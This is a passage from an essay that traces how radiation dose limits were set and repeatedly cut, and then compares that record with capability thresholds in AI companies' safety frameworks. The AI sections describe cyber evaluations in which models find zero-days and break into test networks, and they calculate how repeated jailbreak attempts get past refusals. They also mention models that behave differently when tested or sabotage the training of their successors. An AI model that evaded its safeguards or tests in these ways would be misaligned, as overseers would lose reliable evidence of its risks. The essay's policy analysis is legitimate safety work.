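The NRC estimates that the proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year. Pappas points out that a single nuclear plant can cost more than $30 billion. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and designers of new reactors may gain more from clear requirements than operators of old ones. Still, a saving of this size is weak evidence that ALARA has held back nuclear power.

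David Richardson, who led the INWORKS study, objects that the proposal leaves the workers' limit far too high. He told Pappas that 50 mSv a year over a career would add about 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. That is about twice the ICRP's 1990 estimate for fatal cancers at the same dose. For other carcinogens, American safety regulators treat one extra death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk. Few people receive such high radiation doses, partly because of the ALARA rule that the NRC wants to remove. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected to the process as well. AIP quotes Chanese Forté, a scientist at the group, as saying that regulation must not follow "the suggestive whims of the executive branch".

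### How doses could rise under the same limits

American workers rarely receive more than a small fraction of the limit. The NRC attributes this to employers' efforts to manage doses, which it says are generally based on ALARA.

If 100,000 workers receive an average of 1 mSv a year, the NRC's risk estimate implies that each year of work eventually causes about five cancer deaths among them. At an average of 5 mSv, the number would be 25, and every worker could still be well within the limit. The ICRP relied on low averages when it justified the 50 mSv limit in 1977, and it pointed to ALARA again in 1987 when it put off a cut. Without ALARA, that defence of the limit works only if employers keep doses low for other reasons.

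They may well do so. Existing plants already have the shielding, procedures and trained staff, and the NRC says they can continue as they are. Nieh expects little change at these plants. The effect would probably be greater in new reactors, whose designers could leave out shielding that fails the cost test, since adding it to a finished plant is much more expensive. People who live near plants could also receive higher doses. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas that doses might not stay low without pressure from the regulator. He said present targets for the public are well below 0.25 mSv. The current objective for liquid releases is 0.03 mSv a year.

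A gradual rise might also be harder to notice. Plants whose releases stayed below 0.25 mSv would keep their data for inspectors instead of reporting it every year. The NRC would require reports of workers' monitored doses only above a threshold. The NRC's central register of those doses supplied many of the records for the radiographer study, so the change could leave gaps in the data for future low-dose studies.

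## Why each limit seemed well founded, and what the cases do not share

The dispute over ALARA is the latest of many about whether a limit is low enough. The experts who set each earlier limit thought their evidence was adequate, but they or their successors later lowered most of the limits. The table compares the main cases.

| Limit | Harm guarded against | Evidence | Safety factor | What changed it | Did it stand? |
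|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 0.2 R a day (1934) | Damage to skin and blood | Staff in good departments who seemed well | Ten, or none by Wintz's account | Caution, a larger workforce, more penetrating rays | No, cut in 1950 |
| Radium, 0.1 µCi in the body (1941) | Bone disease and cancer | 27 people, 20 of them ill | Ten, and more by accident | Nothing | Yes, until limits on intake replaced it |
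| Plutonium, 0.3 µCi in the body (1944) | As for radium | Calculation from the radium limit | Radium's ten | Animal experiments | No, cut tenfold in about a year |
| Shoe fitting, 2 R to the feet (1946) | Probably burns and stunted growth | Unclear | Unclear | Surveys, bans and lost appeal | No, shops gave up the machines |
| Workers, 0.3 R a week (1950) | Damage to marrow, possibly cancer and genetic harm | Pre-war experience, animal experiments | None stated | Fear of genetic harm | No, cut in 1958 |
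| Workers, 5 rem a year (1958) | Genetic harm and leukaemia | Flies, mice, radiologists, patients | None stated | Higher estimate of cancer risk | Until 1990, and still US law |
| Lens of the eye, 150 mSv a year | Cataract | A supposed threshold of 15 Sv | Two | Cataracts that appeared decades later | No, cut in 2011 |
| Workers, 20 mSv a year on average (1990) | Fatal cancer | Bomb survivors, followed for about 40 years | None stated | Nothing so far | Yes, but under review |

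Historians and committee members have offered several explanations for the cuts. Each fits some of these cases, but none fits them all.

### Harm that nobody had seen

The explanation that experts counted only the injuries they could see fits the 1934 limit, but not the 1958 cut or the lens limit. Lambert concludes that the limits often changed years after clear evidence of harm, and that the early ones were meant to control immediate effects. But committees made the 1958 cut largely to prevent genetic harm that nobody had observed in people, and doctors could see cataracts and still put the lens threshold 30 times too high.

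Reliance on visible injury lasted a long time. Taylor (1980), in *Some Nonscientific Influences on Radiation Protection Standards and Practice*, said that radiation had not identifiably injured anyone who worked within the 1934 limits. But he added that workers rarely received even the full 5 rem a year allowed in his own time, and that showing the effect of a few rads a year would take millions of subjects. The record of no identifiable injuries therefore came mostly from people whose doses were far below the limit, in groups too small to reveal much.

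Experts sometimes doubted a hidden harm even after somebody had found it. In 1972 testimony accompanying his letter *Proposed Rule Making* (1971), Taylor told the Atomic Energy Commission of statistical signs that about 1 rad could harm a foetus, but said their validity was in some question. Alice Stewart had reported the link between X-rays in pregnancy and childhood leukaemia 14 years earlier. Other researchers replicated her finding, which is now accepted. Lambert cites an estimate that such X-rays caused about 5 per cent of childhood cancers, or some 75 cases a year in Britain and 300 in the United States.

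### Fifty workers at the 1934 limit

Short observation explains more of the cases. Suppose that 50 people each receive 500 mSv a year, roughly the 1934 limit, for five years. The ICRP's 1990 estimate for workers is a 4 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, so

50 workers × 0.5 Sv × 5 years × 0.04 per Sv = 5 extra deaths

Each worker's risk of dying of cancer rises by 10 percentage points. If 20 per cent of people die of cancer anyway, there will also be about ten ordinary cancer deaths in the group.

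Almost none of the extra deaths would occur during the five years. Leukaemia accounts for about a tenth of the ICRP's estimate, or half a death in this group. If that risk is spread evenly over the period from two to 25 years after each exposure, the chance of an extra leukaemia death within the five years is about 2 in 100. It would be somewhat higher if leukaemia tends to appear early in that period. The solid tumours would come decades later. Cataracts would also be slow to appear, although the workers' eyes would reach the ICRP's present threshold of 0.5 Sv after one year. A doctor who examined all 50 workers in the fifth year would probably find no cancer from radiation and could honestly report that the limit was safe.

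The example assumes that the organs receive the full 500 mSv, which the weak X-rays of the 1930s probably did not deliver, and that risk rises linearly with dose. It also assumes that nobody dies early of something else. The Oxford group's estimate gives 12 or 13 extra cases instead of five deaths because it counts non-fatal cancers and, unlike the ICRP's figure, is not reduced for slow exposure.

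To detect the harm with confidence, researchers need both a larger group and several decades. A larger group alone would not have helped much, because among 5,000 workers with the same doses, only about two of the eventual 500 extra deaths would fall within the five years. Following the original 50 until they had all died would help more, but the doctor would then find about 15 cancer deaths where ten were expected, and chance alone produces 15 or more about six times in 100.

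Taylor believed that the delay grows as the dose falls, and estimated it at three to five decades for doses below about 25 to 50 rads. If he was right, each time a limit is lowered, it takes longer to find out whether the new limit is low enough.

### What zero cases can rule out

When nobody in a group has been harmed, statisticians use a simple rule to estimate how high the risk could still be. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all n people escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so zero cases among n people is still compatible with a risk of up to about 3/n, or 6 per cent for 50 workers. The table applies the rule to several groups from the radiation record, using exact values because 3/n is too high for very small groups.

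| Group without the harm | People | Harm looked for | Highest risk still compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclay and Cox's case, 1928 | 1 | Any ill effect | 95% |
| People with 0.5 µCi of radium or less, 1941 | 7 | Symptoms | 35% |
| Workers in the example | 50 | Cancer within five years | 6% |
| People with under 0.1 µCi of radium, 1962 | 161 | Cancer | 2% |
| Dial painters with intakes under 100 µCi | 644 | Bone tumours | 0.5% |

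A lifetime risk of even 0.5 per cent is fairly high by present standards for the public. Researchers would need about 3,000 worker-years without a death to rule out an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000, the most that the ICRP thought workers would ordinarily accept. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The calculation also covers only harm that has had time to appear, so 30,000 worker-years among recently hired staff would provide little evidence about solid tumours.

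By this standard, the radium committee's seven healthy people were almost no evidence of safety. Its limit lasted because the committee also had data on 20 people who were ill. An injured group shows roughly how much radiation does harm, and a committee can then set its limit well below that dose. Mutscheller had data only on healthy people, and adding more of them would not have shown him the dose at which harm began. For these early limits, the size of the samples mattered less than whether they included injured people whose doses were known.

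The lack of known doses was partly a problem of instruments. Rollins's limit depended on the sensitivity of a photographic plate, and nobody could have enforced a limit of 0.1 µCi of radium with the gamma test of 1929. Once Evans could measure radium well enough, the committee could relate the amount to illness. Instruments explain little about the later limits, because dosimeters could measure doses well below them. By then the difficulty was detecting a few extra cancers among many. Kocher, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, noted in *Radiation Protection of the Public* (1990) that studies of natural background had found no link with cancer, even though background doses vary far more than the doses some American standards allow. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, the increase in cancers would be too small for most such studies to detect.

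### Agreement between people who worked together

When several committees reached the same figure, it looked better founded than it was. Mutscheller and Sievert used similar methods, and the British and American genetics committees of 1956 relied on much of the same data.

The committees also shared members. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi (2025), in *Lauriston Taylor*, report that Taylor served on at least 75 committees of 37 organisations. He chaired the American committee for nearly half a century, was the ICRP's secretary from 1938 to 1950, and reorganised the ICRP on the American model after the war. When the two bodies agreed, they were therefore not giving two independent opinions.

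A US government review also seemed to confirm the limits. Congressional hearings in the late 1950s showed that federal agencies took their limits entirely from these private bodies, over which the government had no control. In response, the government set up the Federal Radiation Council. According to Taylor's testimony, the council studied the question for nearly a year with many outside experts and adopted standards that did not differ significantly from the NCRP's.

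Shared members and methods make agreement on a limit less reassuring, though the limit may still be right. Gioacchino Failla helped set both the American X-ray limit and the radium limit, and the radium limit stood. A separate method proved useful for the plutonium limit, where animal experiments exposed the error in the energy calculation within about a year.

### What a safety factor covers

Another explanation is that a safety factor protects against errors about a known harm, but not against a harm that nobody has considered. The X-ray and radium limits fit this well. Mutscheller's limit was low enough to prevent reddened skin, but the more serious danger at that dose was cancer. The radium committee, by contrast, was already guarding against bone cancer. It misjudged the level at which that harm began by a factor of about two, which its safety factor of ten more than covered.

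The lens limit is a counterexample, because the ICRP knew about cataracts but misjudged their threshold by far more than its safety factor of two. A safety factor can also reduce an unknown harm. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, a limit ten times lower means a tenth as many cancers from radiation, even if the committee never considered cancer, though it then cannot know how many remain.

Committees rarely had a scientific reason for the size of the factor. The limit for the public was a tenth of the workers' limit. Kocher calls this factor somewhat arbitrary and says the public's limit was lower because the public gets no direct benefit from the exposure. Taylor remembered a compromise in which the American committee applied the lower limit only to children, who were thought to be more sensitive, because some members objected to applying it to the whole population. He said this was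 done "with tongue in cheek", because obviously nobody could separate children's exposure from everyone else's. If he is right, the tenfold margin was partly a way to get around an objection. Later committees kept the ratio and used it to set other limits.

### What employers could already achieve

Taylor thought "the needs of practice" usually dictated the standards. Wintz's limit of the early 1930s required little new lead shielding, and the Americans cut their limit in 1949 partly because employers could meet the lower one at reasonable cost. The ICRP's 1977 calculation also gave the existing limit. David Sowby, the commission's secretary, had written in an October 1974 letter that the limit derived from acceptable risk "exactly equals the one we have had for the past two decades".

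Limits can also be lowered because a lower limit is feasible. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed that light-water reactors should expose the public to no more than about 5 millirem (0.05 mSv) a year, a twentieth of natural background, because operating plants had shown that they could meet that limit. Taylor supported the goal on behalf of the NCRP in his letter *Proposed Rule Making*. But he wanted the rule to state clearly that it was not based on new evidence of harm, since people who were already worried might conclude that any higher dose was dangerous. He estimated that the proposed figure was about a thousandth of the lowest dose known to have injured anyone.

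This explanation fails for the shoe-fitting standard, because all 12 machines Williams measured exceeded it. It does not explain the 1990 cut either. Where it does apply, the limit mainly reflects how well engineers can shield a source, and it may be far above or below the dose at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

### Who had an interest in the answer

Companies influenced some of the evidence. The US Radium Corporation delayed the Harvard paper on its workers, and makers of shoe-fitting X-ray machines advertised that they complied with a standard. After the war, according to Lambert, the experts had to set limits that did not appear to restrict the growth of nuclear power and weapons. From the late 1960s critics accused the ICRP and NCRP of favouring the nuclear industry, and Taylor was described as "the leading hat wearer of them all". He answered by appealing to the scientists' integrity.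 Dimitrokali and Rentetzi object that this overlooked how much social and political concerns shape such decisions, even when everyone is sincere.

The interests involved did not all favour high limits. In *X-rays for medical imaging*, Malone describes the 1928 recommendations as advocacy for a specialist group, the radiologists, but he also thinks that without the recommendations the growing number of injuries might have pushed X-rays out of medicine. Radiologists wanted to keep using X-rays and were among the people most likely to be hurt by them, whereas shoe manufacturers ran no such risk from their machines. The radium committee included industry representatives and still set the limit that lasted longest, perhaps partly because its members imagined their own wives and daughters carrying the radium.

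Public opinion pushed towards lower limits. Walker (2000), in *Permissible Dose*, a history of American radiation standards, describes radiation as causing more sustained controversy and public fear than any comparable hazard. Walker was the NRC's official historian, as Physics World's *Standard setting in radiation protection* notes, and he concentrates on federal agencies. In 1972 Taylor, speaking for the standard-setters, complained of "unsupportable and unreasonable political and public pressures". Commercial interests therefore explain some delays and some missing evidence better than they explain the limits, which committees cut three times while the nuclear industry was growing or well established.

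### How much of the fall came from new evidence

The workers' limit fell from about 500 mSv a year to 20 in three steps. The table sorts the reasons for each.

| Cut, in mSv a year | New evidence | Changed values | More people exposed | Feasible protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950: 500 to 150 (3.3 times lower) | Little | Committees began to accept that any dose might carry a risk | The main American reason | Yes, at reasonable cost |
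| 1958: 150 to 50 (3 times lower) | Genetic studies and leukaemia in radiologists | More concern for future generations | Yes | Not a main reason |
| 1990: 50 to 20 (2.5 times lower) | The main reason: a fourfold higher risk estimate | If anything, more tolerance of risk | Not a main reason | Average doses were already low |

The reasons for the 1950 cut are disputed. *Maximum Permissible Dose* says the cut has caused much misunderstanding, because people assumed scientists had found radiation to be more harmful than previously thought. The 1958 cut did follow new research, mainly on genetic harm. But by 1977, according to Kocher, the ICRP attributed only about a quarter of the total risk to genetic harm.

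In 1990 the new evidence would have justified a larger cut than the ICRP made. To keep the estimated risk to a worker at the limit unchanged, the ICRP would have had to divide the limit by four, from 50 mSv to 12.5 mSv. At 20 mSv, the estimated risk of fatal cancer was 8 in 10,000 for each year of work, compared with the 5 in 10,000 that the ICRP had accepted in 1977. The public limit changed even less. According to Kocher, 1 mSv a year was already the main limit before the new estimates, with up to 5 mSv allowed in some years, and the commission planned to keep it partly because limits on individual sources were often much lower.

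The total reduction was therefore about 25-fold, and only the last factor of 2.5 came mainly from cancer evidence that has held up. The earlier tenfold reduction came from caution, the growing number of exposed people, and a genetic risk that turned out smaller than feared. This supports Taylor's strongly held, more favourable view of the early experts. He believed they had lowered limits that already protected workers because lower ones were practicable and the public was anxious, not because they kept finding that the limits were injuring people.

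The early limits protected people. Wintz estimated that bringing exposure down to the tolerance dose meant a hundredfold reduction for staff in poorly protected departments. That is more than all the later cuts to the limit combined, though much of the reduction came from the shielding rules of the 1920s. Burns and severe blood damage became much less likely at the new level.

Taylor's view is less convincing on cancer. By the ICRP's 1990 risk estimate, a 47-year career at the 1950 limit of 150 mSv a year would carry about a 28 per cent risk of fatal cancer. Few people can have received such doses, but a limit has to be judged by the doses it permits. The cuts of 1950 and 1958 were needed, even though the committees did not yet have the best reason for them.

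### Do past cuts make another likely?

Three cuts in a row give some reason to expect a fourth. If the experts' errors went equally in both directions, some revisions should have raised the limit, but the main limit for workers has never risen. Experts who can predict that they will later lower a limit already have a reason to lower it now.

However, the limits are a poor record of what scientists learned, because committees tend to respond more to bad news than to good. The ICRP cut the limits when the estimated risk of cancer rose and the cataract threshold fell. The limits did not change when the estimated genetic risk fell, although cancer gave the committees a good reason not to relax them. Taylor testified that authorities in toxicology occasionally raised a permissible level when new evidence or the need for a substance justified it. The absence of increases in the workers' radiation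 limit may reflect how committees behave as much as the direction of their scientific errors.

The last cut was based largely on cancers that appeared as the atomic bomb survivors aged. New evidence of this kind is unlikely to emerge on the same scale, because a survivor who was ten when the bombs fell is now about 91, and most of the cancers in that group have already appeared. The present limit has lasted 36 years, longer than any of its predecessors. The radium limit also survived decades of follow-up, because the extra cases that researchers found did not eliminate its safety margin.

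The limit could still be cut further, but the case for doing so rests on particular evidence and not on the downward trend. If the INWORKS estimate is right, the ICRP would have to halve the limit to 10 mSv a year to bring career risk back to the 4.7 per cent it used as its guide in 1990. The lifetime limit that the NCRP has recommended since 1993 is already fairly close, averaging about 14 mSv a year for someone who works from 18 to 65. If the lower estimates from the industrial radiographers prove more accurate, the same guide gives no reason to go below 20 mSv a year.

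## What the record implies for AI capability thresholds

Many AI developers now publish frameworks that list capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs at each. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight of the policies include conditions for halting development.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. The ICRP used one in 1990, when it treated an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as about the most that workers accept. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and a compute threshold on how much computation went into training it. Companies did not seem to use risk thresholds at the time. The paper recommends them mainly to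 help set capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to base decisions directly on the estimates.

That paper draws on other industries in general, and the detailed comparison with radiation limits below does not come from it. Unless a sentence credits someone else, the conclusions are inferences from the earlier cases.

### How companies and laws set thresholds now

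The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.
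- A model with wide access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could automate research, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's cyber risk as High or Critical, according to SiliconANGLE. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could do severe harm. Most of these definitions depend on words such as "significantly", so the developer's staff have to judge whether a model meets them.

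Laws have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains which capability thresholds they use and how they test for them. California therefore lets each company choose its own capability thresholds, whereas regulators set the dose limits for nuclear plants.

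### One threshold, from threat to safeguard

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

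Nobody can safely test cyberattacks on a working power grid. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* describes the substitutes OpenAI used to test its model Astra. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark about exploiting known flaws, so OpenAI built a harder test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers.

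OpenAI at first said that it could not rule out the Critical level. It later concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level, and that the model therefore "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", as quoted by OODA Loop. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In tests using jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky.

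In November 2026 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same Critical rating (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold may carry on, and even sell the model, if it judges the safeguards good enough, whereas a worker who reaches a dose limit has to stop working with radiation for the rest of the period the limit covers.

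### How the thresholds have moved

The main radiation limit for workers has only fallen, whereas AI thresholds have moved in both directions within three years. The table lists the main changes by Anthropic, which publishes a log of its revisions, and one by OpenAI.

| Date | Change | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | A model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own leads to more tests, no longer to stronger safeguards | Looser | The ability did not need those safeguards at the level first chosen |
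| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Dropped a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold | Looser | Evaluation was too immature to show how large the buffer should be |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Added a threshold for AI research | Tighter | Rapid progress could outpace evaluation |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
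| Apr 2025, OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion in its framework | Looser | Other policies would cover it |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Looser | The main threats did not depend on theft by employees |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Gave up the promise to meet its safety standard whatever competitors do | Looser | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers to set the pace |
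| May 2026, Anthropic | Reworded the threshold for new biological weapons | Disputed | To match the threat better |
| July 2026, Anthropic | Ruled out counting AI help that merely offsets a slowdown in progress | Narrower | The threshold should capture runaway self-improvement |

The February 2026 change matters most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The present policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay in narrower cases, for example when it is clearly ahead of every competitor.

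The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the May 2026 change in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writing that the new wording covers only models that substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon.

Google DeepMind has mostly added detail to its framework. In September 2025 it sharpened its definitions to single out the most critical threats (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added another kind of level, tracked capability levels, in some domains. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April version an improvement but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

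Loosening a threshold can be reasonable. Anthropic chose its replication threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threat, and a company that could never relax a provisional threshold would have a reason not to set one. The problem is that each company decides for itself when to loosen its thresholds. Employers lobbied over radiation dose limits, but they could not change a limit when their own workers' doses approached it.

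### A threshold that Anthropic expects to meet

Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes closest to a numerical limit. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, compared with the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The policy gives an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, so

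9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In the example, that would mean about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed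 the threshold.

Nobody can measure research progress to within 2 per cent, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning. The 1929 radium survey was also too imprecise, since its typical error was larger than the later limit.

In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Allowing for expectations is sensible, because benchmark results appear only after the research behind them is done. Anthropic also admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But it did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders have little to check.

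Development continued after the threshold was met, but a developer that meets it is expected to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of AI development, test its models' behaviour and have the findings reviewed externally.

### Ceilings, floors and full marks

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether models can break into a company network by themselves. The institute spent five months designing and securing the simulated network, Zero Energy, and planted no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer."

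GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limitations: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the model can do but weaker evidence that a criminal could use the public version to break into a well-defended company.

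The score also doesn't show how much harder a network the model could have defeated. Twelve successes out of 12 imply, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its true success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent. Models had already outgrown one of the institute's earlier ranges in this way. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described the general problem in July, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

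Another test of GPT-6 Astra gave a less alarming result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39 per cent of its hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none of its "Elite" challenges. The Elite challenges used real software and hardware, so the two tests do not contradict each other. A company that had relied on the Elite challenges alone could still have concluded that the model was unable to attack well-protected targets successfully.

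A failed test is weak evidence when evaluators run it only a few times. By the rule for zero cases, a model that fails ten times out of ten could still succeed on up to 26 per cent of attempts. An attacker can simply keep trying. If a model succeeds once in ten tries, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81 per cent

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite weakness, that models occasionally fail at things they can usually do. It uses 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, or 16 answers in a row.

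If errors were spread randomly across questions, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would answer 16 in a row correctly only 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster in particular questions, especially those that depend on seeing a picture accurately.

The distinction between a model's best and least reliable performance matters for thresholds, although the exam did not test dangerous abilities. A test of dangerous ability should look for the model's best performance, because an attacker needs only one success. For a safeguard, which has to work every time, the least reliable performance matters more. At a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past the model. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring may catch the person first, but a single refusal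 rate makes the protection look stronger than it is.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its evidence.

### Which explanations carry over

The closest parallel between AI capability thresholds and the early radiation limits is that both depend on what weak instruments can measure. Electroscopes could not detect small amounts of radium. AI tests fail at the top of the scale instead, because they cannot distinguish between models that get full marks.

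Unlisted harms are also a problem. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers them specifically. Mowshowitz calls the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. Such omissions may matter more for AI than they did for radiation, because a lower dose limit can prevent cancers that the committee never considered, while a filter that blocks questions about viruses does nothing to stop a cyberattack. Broader measures, such as protecting a model from theft, help against more kinds of misuse.

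The lesson about delayed harm applies less neatly to AI. Someone who uses AI to break into a network can do damage within hours, whereas a tumour takes decades to appear. But Anthropic's sabotage threshold includes a model that interferes with the training of its successors, and the effect might not show until much later. Even when harm is immediate, a clean record offers little reassurance about rare disasters. Three years without a catastrophe would, on their own, rule out only an annual risk above 63 per cent.

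Agreement between the frameworks is also weaker evidence than it looks. METR found the same main elements in many company policies, and GovAI notes that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law and a company's framework may therefore use similar thresholds only because lawmakers borrowed from the company. The ICRP and NCRP agreed partly for the same reason. Separate tests of the same model, such as Irregular's and the AI Security Institute's, are more useful because each can reveal what the other missed.

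Anthropic is fairly open about limits that fit what practice can already achieve. Its policy puts the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, so readers can see the gap between what Anthropic expects to achieve and what it thinks the risk calls for. At the threshold for new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep roughly its present protections and widen their scope, while its industry recommendation would probably require security that could withstand well-funded attackers. Wintz combined what was achievable and what the risk called for in one number when he chose a tolerance dose that hospitals could easily meet.

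Safeguards can reassure people more than they should, as the certificates for shoe-fitting machines did. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Contractors are presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added risk may have been slight, but the safeguards did not cover everyone who used the models. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August risk report.

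### Where the comparison fails

AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement, as radiation does. A benchmark score is closer to the vague old erythema dose than to the roentgen. Training compute is more exact, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below the European threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this problem in June, when it proposed a law with a starting threshold of 10²⁵ operations and suggested that lawmakers might later need one based on capability.

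AI capability has no dose-response curve either. When the ICRP estimated 4 deaths in 10,000 workers per rem, it could compare the result with the risk in other jobs. Nobody can say how many more attacks will succeed when a model's score on hard challenges rises from 17 to 39 per cent. The number depends on who has access to the model, what they want, how well their targets defend themselves and whether defenders use it to fix flaws first.

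The hazard from AI also changes much faster than the hazard from radiation. An X-ray of a given energy does the same damage today as it did in 1934, so a dose limit can remain useful for decades. AI models defeated the AI Security Institute's weakly defended network and its hardened one about seven months apart. By comparison, Britain took nine years to put the ICRP's 1990 limits into its regulations.

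Perhaps the most important difference is how much harm a single mistake could do. Radiation limits that were too high seriously harmed workers, but the harm came one person at a time, and a later committee could prevent much of the rest. The radium committee based its limit on 20 people who were already ill. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Nobody would want to wait for several such events to learn where to set a limit, and after the worst kind there might be no chance to try again.

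Finally, a dose limit caps exposure itself, while a capability threshold usually requires safeguards without capping the risk. The remaining risk depends on how well the safeguards work and on what other developers do. A nuclear plant that keeps doses low protects its workers even if the plant next door does not, but attackers whom one AI company refuses to help may use another company's model. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were closer to the leading models than in 2025, when they had trailed by six to ten months, though it had not yet compared them with the most recent jumps in cyber capability.

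### Wider margins

The radium record gives the best support for a wide margin. The radium committee had no scientific basis for its safety factor of ten, yet the factor covered the committee's error about where harm began. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because nobody could say what size it should be, but even an arbitrary margin can be far better than none.

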